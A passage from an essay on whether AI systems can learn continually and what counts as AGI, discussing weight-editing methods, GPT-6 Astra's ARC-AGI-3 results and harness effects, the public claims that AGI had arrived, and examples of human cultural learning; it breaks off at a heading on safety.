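But a model can reason in writing. The top layer's result can become a word, which the bottom layer reads in the next round. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words can therefore carry out up to a million steps in sequence, although very little information passes from top to bottom each time. A word chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits.

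Byrnes answers that the model's written reasoning is only more text in the context window. The textbooks already explain what a matrix is. If the model could not understand those explanations quickly enough to write something useful, he sees no reason it would understand its own additions any better.

His critics think it might, because the model can write for a particular reader. It could try several explanations of a matrix, keep the one that helps most, and use it when it reaches the next concept. Reinforcement learning could reward it for doing this well. In the invented example, suppose that a well-chosen explanation reduces the layers needed for each concept from 30 to 5. A chain of eight concepts then takes 40 layers, which leaves 60 for the problem itself. If the best possible explanation only reduces the number to 25, the model runs out of layers after four concepts. The two sides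 disagree about how much a good explanation can reduce the number of layers needed, and nobody has measured this.

One of the critics concedes that current models are bad at continual learning, and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to build this ability. The critic adds that a model may rarely need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra while in use, because pretraining has already covered so much.

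The model could also get around the limit without understanding the whole subject at once. To find an eigenvalue, it could copy out the definition, replace each technical term with that term's own definition, and continue until only arithmetic is left. Each step is short, and the model writes down the results as it goes. Byrnes accepts that a model could follow any procedure like this, much as a clerk could carry out a computer program by hand, but he doubts that it would understand what it was doing. That wouldn't matter for many practical tasks, but it does for his test, which requires answers that no procedure in the books supplies. Still, many students apply definitions mechanically before they understand them, and he hasn't shown that a model couldn't do something similar if it wrote for long enough.

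Byrnes thinks the billions that companies spend on training data support his view. But as with Excel environments, a company might buy training data even for a model that could learn the material from a manual. The recent proofs of open mathematical problems are impressive, but they don't refute him either, because he can say that the models combined concepts they had already learned in pretraining.

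Byrnes's own experiment would largely decide the question if someone ran it with a very capable model. It would need at least three versions:

1. The model gets the textbooks in its context window and has to answer immediately.
2. It gets the same textbooks and as much written reasoning as it wants.
3. It continues its pretraining on the textbooks, so that its weights change, and then answers without them.

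Byrnes expects only the third version to succeed. If his critics are right, the second could do much better than the first and improve as the model writes more. If all three failed, as roughly happened with Li and colleagues' small model, the result would suggest that the model learns poorly, but it would not settle whether fixed weights are the obstacle. Removing linear algebra would be difficult because it is used throughout physics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning.

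An easier test to run would use invented mathematics, as some tasks in CL-bench do. The testers could write several systems of equal length, in which understanding the last concept requires two, four, eight or sixteen earlier ones. They would then check whether long written reasoning lets a model handle more of these dependencies before it fails. If the model always failed at about the same number, however much it wrote, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view.

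### Turning a document into a change in the weights

Some researchers are trying to avoid the limits of the context window by moving its contents into the weights. The basic method is *context distillation*. One copy of a model reads a document and answers questions about it. A second copy gets the questions without the document, and training adjusts its weights until it gives the same answers. In symbols, the training looks for new weights θ′ that make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many questions:

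KL( p(y given x and c, using θ) ‖ p(y given x, using θ′) )

Here *c* is the document, *x* is a question, *y* is a possible answer, and θ is the original weights. KL measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first. When the two copies agree exactly, KL is zero and the second copy behaves as though it had been given the document.

Doing this separately for every document is slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trained another network, called a *hypernetwork*, to predict the result. It reads a document once and, in less than a second, produces a LoRA adapter, which is a compact set of changes to the main model's weights. A layer of 4,000 by 4,000 weights contains 16 million numbers, for example, but an adapter can alter all of them using two narrow tables with a total of 64,000 numbers, 0.4% as many. The original weights stay the same, and the adapter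 can be added or removed at any time.

In one test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in a long document and asked the model for it after removing the document. The method remained almost perfectly accurate with documents of up to 40,000 tokens, five times as long as the model's context window. On SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, it reached 82.5% of the score the same model got when it had the text.

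Context distillation trains a model to respond without a document the way a copy of it responds with the document in its context. This can make what the copy learned last, but it doesn't improve the copy's understanding. If the copy couldn't understand a linear algebra textbook, the model would learn to reproduce its confusion. Byrnes doesn't count such methods as continual learning, by which he means acquiring new ways of thinking and not just more information.

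They might help in stages, though. If a model could understand the first chapter in its context window and move it into the weights, it might then have enough layers free to understand the second. Doc-to-LoRA would have to do this many times without losing the earlier chapters, and it makes a separate adapter for each document. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, warn that storing these adapters becomes unsustainable when documents keep arriving. They combine the hypernetwork's intermediate results for several documents and turn the combination into one adapter of the usual size. This worked better than merging the finished adapters. But an adapter of fixed size can hold only so much, so a model that kept learning for years would eventually need more room or have to forget something.

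The method now works with much larger models. Charakorn and colleagues mainly used one with 2 billion weights, while *Internalizer* (2026) reports adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. Given only the earlier words of a document, the adapted model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This shows that it had stored much of the wording, but not that it could use the contents. The documents were at most 4,096 tokens long, whereas the Kalamang grammar has around 100,000.

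*vSFT* (2026) comes closer to ordinary teaching. It uses a hypernetwork to let an agent change its weights repeatedly as it works, in response to a supervisor's comments. If an agent learned well this way, each correction would change the agent itself, whereas corrections to Patel's saxophone pupils change only the notes they leave behind.

### What deployed models retain

The leading language-model products still work much like the systems that took *Continual Learning Exam*. Their weights do not normally change when a user teaches them something. Instead, they store text, in the form of saved facts about the user, files of standing instructions, summaries of earlier work, and packaged skills.

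Developers have reasons for keeping the weights fixed. Most conversations end without a reliable sign of which answers were good, so it is unclear what a model should learn from them. Training on new material can also damage older skills, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. A network that learns a new client's bookkeeping system might get worse at arithmetic because the same weights serve both tasks, whereas a human bookkeeper usually would not.

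Some companies train their models on what happens in use. The makers of the coding tool Cursor have updated their model from its work for users as often as every five hours. These updates spread lessons from some users to everyone who uses the tool. But the developer still chooses the data and decides what counts as success, so this is still human-directed training, with much shorter intervals between versions. A programmer who explains her firm's unusual conventions on Monday still can't count on the model to know them on Tuesday, unless the harness has written them down.

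## GPT-6 Astra in games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of small, unfamiliar games, comes without the explanations that people provide in a grammar book or a manual. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and two executives announced that AGI had arrived.

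### How the games work

The foundation's own studio made 135 games by hand. It published 25 as a demonstration and kept the rest back. Astra's main scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as much harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The remaining 55 are for a prize competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and a model receives this grid as text. Each turn, the player presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a square, though each game allows only some of these. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send its moves.

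The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green meaning "go". They wanted the games to need only very basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some shapes pursue goals. Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The designers consider two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs put together.

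Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player may win it by accident. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones with something new, and the studio checks that a program making a million random moves can't win any of these later levels.

### How the score compares a player with people

For each level that a player completes, the score is

(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the player took. If people need 10 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking does not count as an action. A level score can rise slightly above 100%, to make up for a weaker level elsewhere, but a game score cannot. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five scored levels, a player who matched people on the first level and then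 got stuck would receive about 7%.

This is a practical version of one part of Chollet's formula. It counts experience directly, and the games were chosen to keep priors small.

To set the human baseline, the foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco. They had no training and saw each game only once. Most games had about ten players. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first used the second-best player's result, but that meant one lucky run could set the standard.

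The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Most individuals did much worse. In the published results for the 25 public games, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. A score of 100% means finishing every game as efficiently as the typical person who got through each level.

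### What went wrong in the spring

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. The foundation then reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning, and published its findings in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them into place, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

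GPT-5.5 had nearly the opposite problem. In a game about mirrored movement, it mentioned the mirror effect but never settled on it, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Both models often played by the rules of a game in their training data that the new game only slightly resembled. Someone who thinks language models only retrieve old skills would have predicted this.

### What each harness lets a model remember

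Scores rose quickly after that, but part of the rise depends on what information the harness kept for each model between moves.

| Model | Date | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
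| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

OpenAI investigated the harness's effect in July because it was surprised that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics scored 7.8% on puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes of the low score. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record holds about 42 pictures, and by its two-hundredth move a model could no longer see most of what it had tried.

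OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning. The other, called *compaction*, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. Its weights were the same in both runs.

In September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra in two setups. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The foundation reports scores at each level of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

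| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. For this model, remembering what it had worked out mattered far more than thinking longer about each move. Oddly, a little private reasoning was worse than none in the Standard harness. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

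Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a roughly eightfold improvement in about two months.

Which of Astra's scores matters more depends on the question. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it makes sense to treat all models alike when comparing one company's with another's. But the human testers kept their memories between moves, so if we want to know whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, it seems odd to take away its reasoning after every move and then penalize it for forgetting.

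A harness can also contain more suspicious help, such as a strategy for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built after studying a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the researchers had presumably supplied a strategy that suited only some games. The adapter's two settings contain no strategy for any game, and any developer can use them. With a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level, according to TNW. How much this result shows about Opus 5's ability depends on what Nvidia put into the harness.

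### Astra in a maze with guards

The foundation describes how Astra approached one public game, a kind of maze that nine of 13 human testers finished. For this run, the foundation used a third harness that let Astra write and run its own programs.

1. Astra began by learning to move around, and wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. The maze has guards, so Astra added a second program containing the rules of combat.
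3. Some of the enemies patrol. Astra wrote a third program to model their movements.
4. A fourth program compared what Astra's model of the game predicted with what appeared on the screen, so that it could notice when a rule was wrong.

Opus 4.7 lacked that last step when it kept its theory about teleporting. A player with a working model of the game can also test plans in it and make real moves only when a plan works there. The human testers had neither a computer to program nor a notepad, so the foundation treats results from this harness as the joint work of the AI model and its tools.

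Astra can build such a model without running code. In a game with coloured parts that lengthen, shorten and rotate, it invented a shorthand for its notes. One line recorded which squares to click to shorten one part, rotate another and lengthen a third. Another, from the eighth and last level, was a plan to extend one part to length 3, retract a second to 2, then shorten the first to 1. Nobody had told Astra that the parts had lengths or that the squares were controls.

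### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

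The comparison slightly favors Astra. The foundation paid its testers $5 for each game they finished and nothing for finishing in few moves, so they had no reason to spend time working out how to use fewer. They also had to stop after half an hour. On the other hand, nobody told the models how they would be scored either, and the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level.

Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The score is based on moves and not cost, which seems right if the question is whether a system can learn from little experience.

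### What is left of the dependence objection

Agent57 needed a separate training run for each Atari game, and up to 41 years of play. Astra played 55 unfamiliar games with the same weights and learned each one in fewer moves than people usually take. No engineer had trained it on those games, and no user explained them.

One step of the dependence objection is that a system can get any number of skills from its makers and still be unable to gain another without their help. That remains possible, and it was roughly true of the models of spring 2026, but it isn't true of Astra, at least in games like these. Anyone who presses the objection against Astra now has to argue that it learns too narrow a range of things or doesn't keep what it learns.

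ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result, and a single careful experiment can establish a rule. By contrast, a new sales manager who changes a price can't tell from one month's orders whether the change worked. Each game also has a definite way to win, and the screen shows when the player has reached the next level. Much office work has no such signal, so an employee may do it badly for a year before anyone notices.

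The results also don't show lasting learning. Players have to carry what they learn from one level to the next, but the test ends with the game. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the business research firm Forrester, says that the learning "dies with the run". A fresh copy of Astra would have to work out the maze again unless someone saved its notes.

People also built the training that made Astra good at learning, and the harness that lets it remember. That matters less because, as with Swampman, the origin of an ability to learn doesn't make it any less real. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), other models also had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model.

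Human help can even hinder Astra. Over the past year, OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote instructions showing its models how to do things at the company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says a number of these now make Astra's work worse, because it finds better approaches by itself.

### Whether Astra had practised on similar games

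A stronger doubt is that Astra may have been trained on games made to resemble these. The format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and anyone can play the 25 demonstration games. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, and the foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared this way from its official results, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

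OpenAI says in a footnote to its launch announcement that the changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This covers the harness but not the training, so the model may still have practised on similar games, though there is no direct evidence of this comparable to the colour codes that turned up in Gemini's reasoning.

There are reasons to doubt that such practice explains everything. The semi-private games differ from the public ones by design. GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score on the public games without new training, just by keeping its reasoning and summaries. It also beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended, although it would have known about the first *Slay the Spire*.

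Even if Astra did practise on a million similar games, it could not have known beforehand where the guards in a new maze would patrol or what a click would do. It would have learned how to investigate small grid games and then used that skill to learn each new one, as people who have played video games since childhood may also do. But the practice would make Astra's scores weaker evidence about its abilities outside such games.

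Testing Astra on new games in another format could help show whether its results depend on practice with the old one. The new games might involve chance, or have things that keep moving while the player thinks. If human players found them no harder than the old games but Astra did far worse, practice on the old format would be a likely explanation.

### Who said that AGI had arrived, and what they meant

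Brockman ended his press briefing on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, he said, "for me personally, I do think we're there", but left users to judge for themselves. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

Brockman gave no testable definition, but he told Stratechery that the real question is whether a system can learn, "learn from you" and adapt to your needs. He considers it a detail whether the memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad. This is a learning definition that includes teachability and accepts saved notes. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes a different definition to Brockman, "systems generally smarter than humans", which is closer to a performance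 definition.

ARC-AGI-3 supports only part of what Brockman told Stratechery. It is good evidence that Astra can learn, but the games have no teacher, so they don't test how well it learns from one. An employee who quickly works out a new computer system may still be slow to understand what her manager wants.

Huang's post contained no definition. In March, he had said "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast when asked whether AI could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. That is a strange performance test. Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last, and that he gave 100,000 AI agents a "zero percent" chance of building Nvidia.

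In reply to the September post, Gary Marcus said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly does, since Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and, according to TNW, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That is a reason to want evidence from somebody else, though it doesn't make his claim false.

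Marcus referred to ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage (2024) set out in a bet about the future of AI. They include writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AGI Society reports that both men would consider success in at least eight tasks strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and it is right that hardly any human could do eight of them. Passing would be remarkable, but failing would be little evidence that a system lacks ordinary human generality. The test also measures finished performance, whereas Marcus argued in February that flexibility is what has historically mattered.

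AGI Society compared Astra against many proposed tests, from Turing's to Goertzel's robot student, rather than choosing its own definition of general intelligence. For Turing's test, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with what other OpenAI systems had done, such as finding the Navier–Stokes proof.

The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark was the best evidence that Astra is AGI, wrote, "We are not claiming that it is AGI." Its co-founder Mike Knoop added that the evidence was still lacking. This is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI, which covers every skill a human can acquire. Astra has met the efficiency standard, measured in actions, for one kind of skill.

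Forrester concluded from the same results that AGI is here but "just barely competent". Its definition of AGI also includes learning new skills, along with collaborating and building tools. But it had decided in 2025 that the first stage of AGI would only need to work within a specific domain under close supervision, and it accepts learning that lasts for one session. So Forrester and the foundation agree on what Astra did and that learning matters, but disagree about how much learning is enough.

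Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, took the claim to mean that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. Failing at one such thing would refute the claim as he understood it. Under a definition based on learning, the next step would be to show Astra how the child does it and see whether it could then do the same.

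## Human beings, who are also taught

The eight-year-old in Walsh's challenge has had a lot of help too. Her parents taught her to tie her shoes, a teacher taught her to read, and she learned both with a brain shaped by evolution. If a system that owes its skills to others isn't generally intelligent, then neither she nor anyone else seems to be.

The reply that people are also taught defeats the crudest form of the dependence objection, that a system's past training counts against it, because much of what happens in a school is also training directed by people. The reply is weaker against the complaint that a system still needs its makers to gain its next skill. To find out whether people have a similar need, we have to look at what they manage when nobody teaches them.

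### Burke and Wills at Cooper's Creek

Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, argues in *A Cultural Species* (2008) that people depend heavily on what they learn from others. He supports this with the fate of Robert Burke's well-equipped expedition, which set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Burke left a base camp at Cooper's Creek, in the desert interior, with William Wills, John King, a man named Gray, several camels and twelve weeks of food. They reached the north coast in eight weeks, ran short of food on the way back and ate their pack animals. Gray died. The other three got back to the camp to find their support crew had just left. They couldn't carry enough water to reach the nearest settlement, so they had to live off the land.

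The local Yandruwandha people were living well on fish and on bread made from nardoo, a small fern. The explorers never worked out how to catch the fish. They learned to find and pound nardoo and ate what seemed to be plenty, but they grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died in mid-1861.

Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, which the body needs to use food. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the resulting cakes to ash, and each step made the enzyme less harmful. However, a medical review, *Wernicke's encephalopathy*, treats it as only speculation that the explorers soaked their nardoo too briefly.

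In the public lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) said of European explorers stranded in unfamiliar places that "no general intelligence bailed them out", though any local adolescent could have found food there. He concludes that people owe their success to knowledge passed down to them and not to their intelligence. If he is right, an adult in an unfamiliar environment resembles a language model given a task unlike anything in its training data.

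But the explorers' failure shows more clearly that they were not taught than that they could not learn. The anthropologist Philip Clarke gives a fuller account in a chapter of the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023). The Yandruwandha brought the men so much fish and nardoo that Wills described them as "positively unable to eat any more". But the nardoo came ready to eat, and the men did not know how to prepare it or even what the plant looked like. Wills went looking one day for a nardoo tree. A week later, King noticed the spore cases lying all over the ground. Burke was slow to accept help, and once angrily refused a gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver.

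Two other members of the expedition did much better. Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson got lost while carrying messages to Burke and ran out of supplies. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them in the care of local people and went for help. When he came back with a doctor, McPherson was searching the ground, apparently for nardoo, and Lyons was baking it into cakes, which they had lived on for weeks. They knew no more about the desert than Burke did, so presumably their hosts had shown them what to do. The comparison is imperfect, because they hadn't just crossed a continent and they ate nardoo for a shorter time.

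King survived by joining a Yandruwandha band. The women gave him nardoo, the men sometimes gave him fish, and he shot birds for them in return.

Trial and error would have taught the explorers very little, because nardoo satisfied their hunger while it harmed them. Near the end, Wills wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant". Unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3, who sees the result of a bad move on the next screen, the explorers had no immediate sign of their mistake.

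A population can learn from effects too slow or faint for one person to notice. Cassava root releases cyanide, and people in South America make it safe by scraping, grating and washing it, boiling the liquid, leaving the solids for two days and then baking them. A shorter treatment removes much of the bitterness but leaves enough poison to do harm over time. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, a March 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Henrich said such a method could develop without anyone understanding it, because families who happened to process the root more thoroughly would be healthier and have more children, and their neighbours would copy them.

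### Deaf children who made a language

Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua grew up apart from one another and used home-made gestures with their families. Then a school for special education in Managua, and later a vocational school, brought hundreds of them together. The teachers tried to teach spoken Spanish and lip-reading, but mostly failed. The pupils combined their gestures into a shared system in the playground and on the bus. Younger children who arrived later turned it into a full language, with a grammar that no adult had taught them.

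The best evidence comes from comparing pupils who arrived at different times. The psychologist Ann Senghas and her colleagues asked people to retell a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans, who gestured as they spoke, showed the rolling and the descent in one movement. Deaf people from the first group of pupils often did the same. Those who joined later usually made one sign for rolling and another for descending. Languages generally divide events into parts like this, which lets speakers recombine them. The later pupils can't simply have copied the habit, because they used separate signs more often than the people around them did.

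They did have other help. The schools brought them together, their families had given them gestures, and older pupils supplied a first version of the language. Humans had also been using language for a very long time, and researchers disagree about how much of the grammar came from that inheritance. But nobody knew the new language yet, so nobody could choose lessons in it or correct the pupils' mistakes.

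A reader's comment in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019) suggests why children managed something hard to do deliberately. People are bad at planning a system that normally grows out of thousands of small changes, but a group that uses a language every day makes those changes without planning them. The children also got quick feedback, which Burke and Wills lacked, because a child can see at once whether a friend has understood.

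### Comparing evolution and school with training

Evolution passes on far less information than pretraining does, so in this respect it is more like designing a network and its training algorithm, and childhood is more like pretraining. The human genome has about three billion letters, with four possibilities for each, so it can hold at most six billion bits. A model with a trillion sixteen-bit weights can hold sixteen trillion bits, more than 2,600 times as much, so the genome can't contain anything like a model's store of facts. People who say that humans are also trained often compare evolution with pretraining because both take a long time and leave a learner that can pick up new tasks quickly.

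Evolution also didn't prepare people for a fixed list of tasks. It may have given them some readiness for language, but their ancestors didn't survive by doing algebra. Judging by the Swampman thought experiment, it also doesn't matter that evolution rather than a company built the human ability to learn.

Some animals inherit much more of what they need than people do. Henrich told Patel that camels escaped in the Australian desert and many now live wild there, because they can smell water a mile away and digest plants that would poison a person. In the models he works with, inherited instincts do best when the environment changes slowly, and learning from others does best when it changes at a moderate pace. When it changes fast, individuals must learn for themselves, because their parents' knowledge is out of date.

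Childhood differs from pretraining too. A language model is trained on tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth of text selected by its developers. A child has far less to learn from, but she can act, ask questions and see what happens. Much of her learning also needs no instructor. *A Cultural Species* describes an experiment in which researchers fitted young barn owls with prism goggles that shifted everything they saw. Within weeks, without being taught, the owls could locate sounds as well as other owls could, and their brains had apparently grown new connections.

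School is more like the later training a laboratory gives a model, since teachers also set exercises and mark them. But someone who has left school can learn a new employer's filing system without going back, whereas a released model's weights normally stay fixed.

People learn some skills slowly. According to Henrich, hunters in foraging societies reach their physical peak in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40, and 18-year-olds don't yet bring home enough to feed themselves.

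Driving is a harder example to interpret. A teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, whereas companies train self-driving cars on billions of miles of data. One critic objects that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world. Steven Byrnes accepts this but argues that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend eighteen years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours. The critic thinks a much larger version of an existing method could probably match human drivers after about two years of real driving. If that means continuous driving, it is nearly 600 times as much practice as the teenager gets.

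### Humanity had no outside trainer

Byrnes responds to the claim that humans are trained too by arguing that humanity as a whole had no teacher, even though individuals do. People invented mathematics, science and the modern economy without outside instruction, using much the same brains as their ancestors had 100,000 years ago. Language models, by contrast, have improved because people gave them larger networks, more data and new training methods. Byrnes predicts that millions of models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore, would not build up knowledge as humanity did.

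AI that trains other AI would not meet his challenge. He compares the human genome to the program that trains a model. An AI that improved this program would then be like early humans breeding cleverer descendants, but people got from stone tools to nuclear weapons without doing that.

The argument is about whole populations over thousands of years, so it can't set the standard for a single system. Burke was as generally intelligent as anyone else, but he could not have invented mathematics at Cooper's Creek. The fair comparison is between humanity and many AI systems that pass on what they learn.

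Even human groups don't always accumulate knowledge. Henrich's example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the mainland. When Europeans arrived, it had about 4,000 inhabitants and only about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. He thinks the islanders gradually lost skills because they had too few people to learn from, though other researchers dispute how much population size explains.

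He also describes an experiment that he and Michael Muthukrishna ran with 100 people. Each "generation" tried to reproduce a picture with complicated editing software, then wrote advice for the next. Some participants could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the tenth generation, everyone with five predecessors was more skilled than anyone with one. So a group's size and connections can greatly affect how skilled its members become, even when they are equally able.

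AI systems could have an advantage here. One reply to Byrnes is that a million copies of a model could each gather a week's experience, and the developer could then train the next version on all of it. Byrnes expects this to go wrong eventually, because the models would train on their own mistakes and become more confident in them.

Whether he is right depends on how well the training material is filtered. If a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own writing, in the ideal case it learns nothing, because no other model could predict that writing better than it already does. Suppose instead that it answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and trains only on the answers that pass a check.

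| Check (invented figures) | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| A reliable outside check | 570 | 40 | 93% |
| The model's own judgement, when its errors look convincing | 300 | 320 | 48% |

With the reliable check, the next version learns from better answers than the old one usually gave, while with the misleading check it learns from worse ones, as Byrnes fears. Human groups also had outside checks, such as failed harvests and sick children, but these often took generations to work.

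Henrich worries that identical AI systems that copied one another perfectly might lack the variety of human groups. He told Patel that many innovations began as copying errors or chance meetings, and that wars, epidemics and bad weather keep presenting these groups with new problems. He agreed that running many different versions of the systems could help.

AI systems come closest to meeting the challenge in mathematics. In 2026 they proved results that no person had, such as the one on the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics also has an unusually good outside check, because a computer can verify a formal proof. AI systems could in principle add each verified theorem to a library and build on it for years without accumulating errors. Byrnes points out that human mathematicians got a long way without such software, but that isn't a reason to deny it to machines.

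These proofs still don't fully meet Byrnes's challenge. The systems had learned centuries of human mathematics in pretraining, and people gave them famous problems to solve. Byrnes also doubts that a model could work with a new concept for months and build others on it unless its weights changed. A single proof can't settle this, however difficult. Better evidence would be a new field of mathematics in which the latest results depended on concepts from earlier AI work, which depended on still earlier AI work, with no human choosing what to pass on.

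### Whether people are general at all

Everyone in this dispute so far has taken human beings as the example of general intelligence, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* denies that human intelligence is general. It rejects two reasons for thinking so. The first is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, but she can't play chess like a grandmaster. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics, but even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, is no match for programs that are fairly easy to write. The paper concludes that people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution, and seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

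Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to this argument. They hold that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That is true of every physical system, so nothing could be general in this sense. The chess example is weaker. Carlsen's losses show that machines can reach a higher level, but he learned a game that played no part in human evolution, and he could learn others. *A Cultural Species* offers better evidence about human breadth. People with much the same genes live by hunting in the Arctic, gardening in tropical forests and herding in deserts, a wider range of ways to live than that of all other primates combined.

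The paper's own goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything they do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. This goal is more demanding than a definition of AGI based on learning, which only requires a system to learn across the human range of tasks. We can test whether a machine meets that requirement without settling whether the human range should be called "general".

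### What this means for safety

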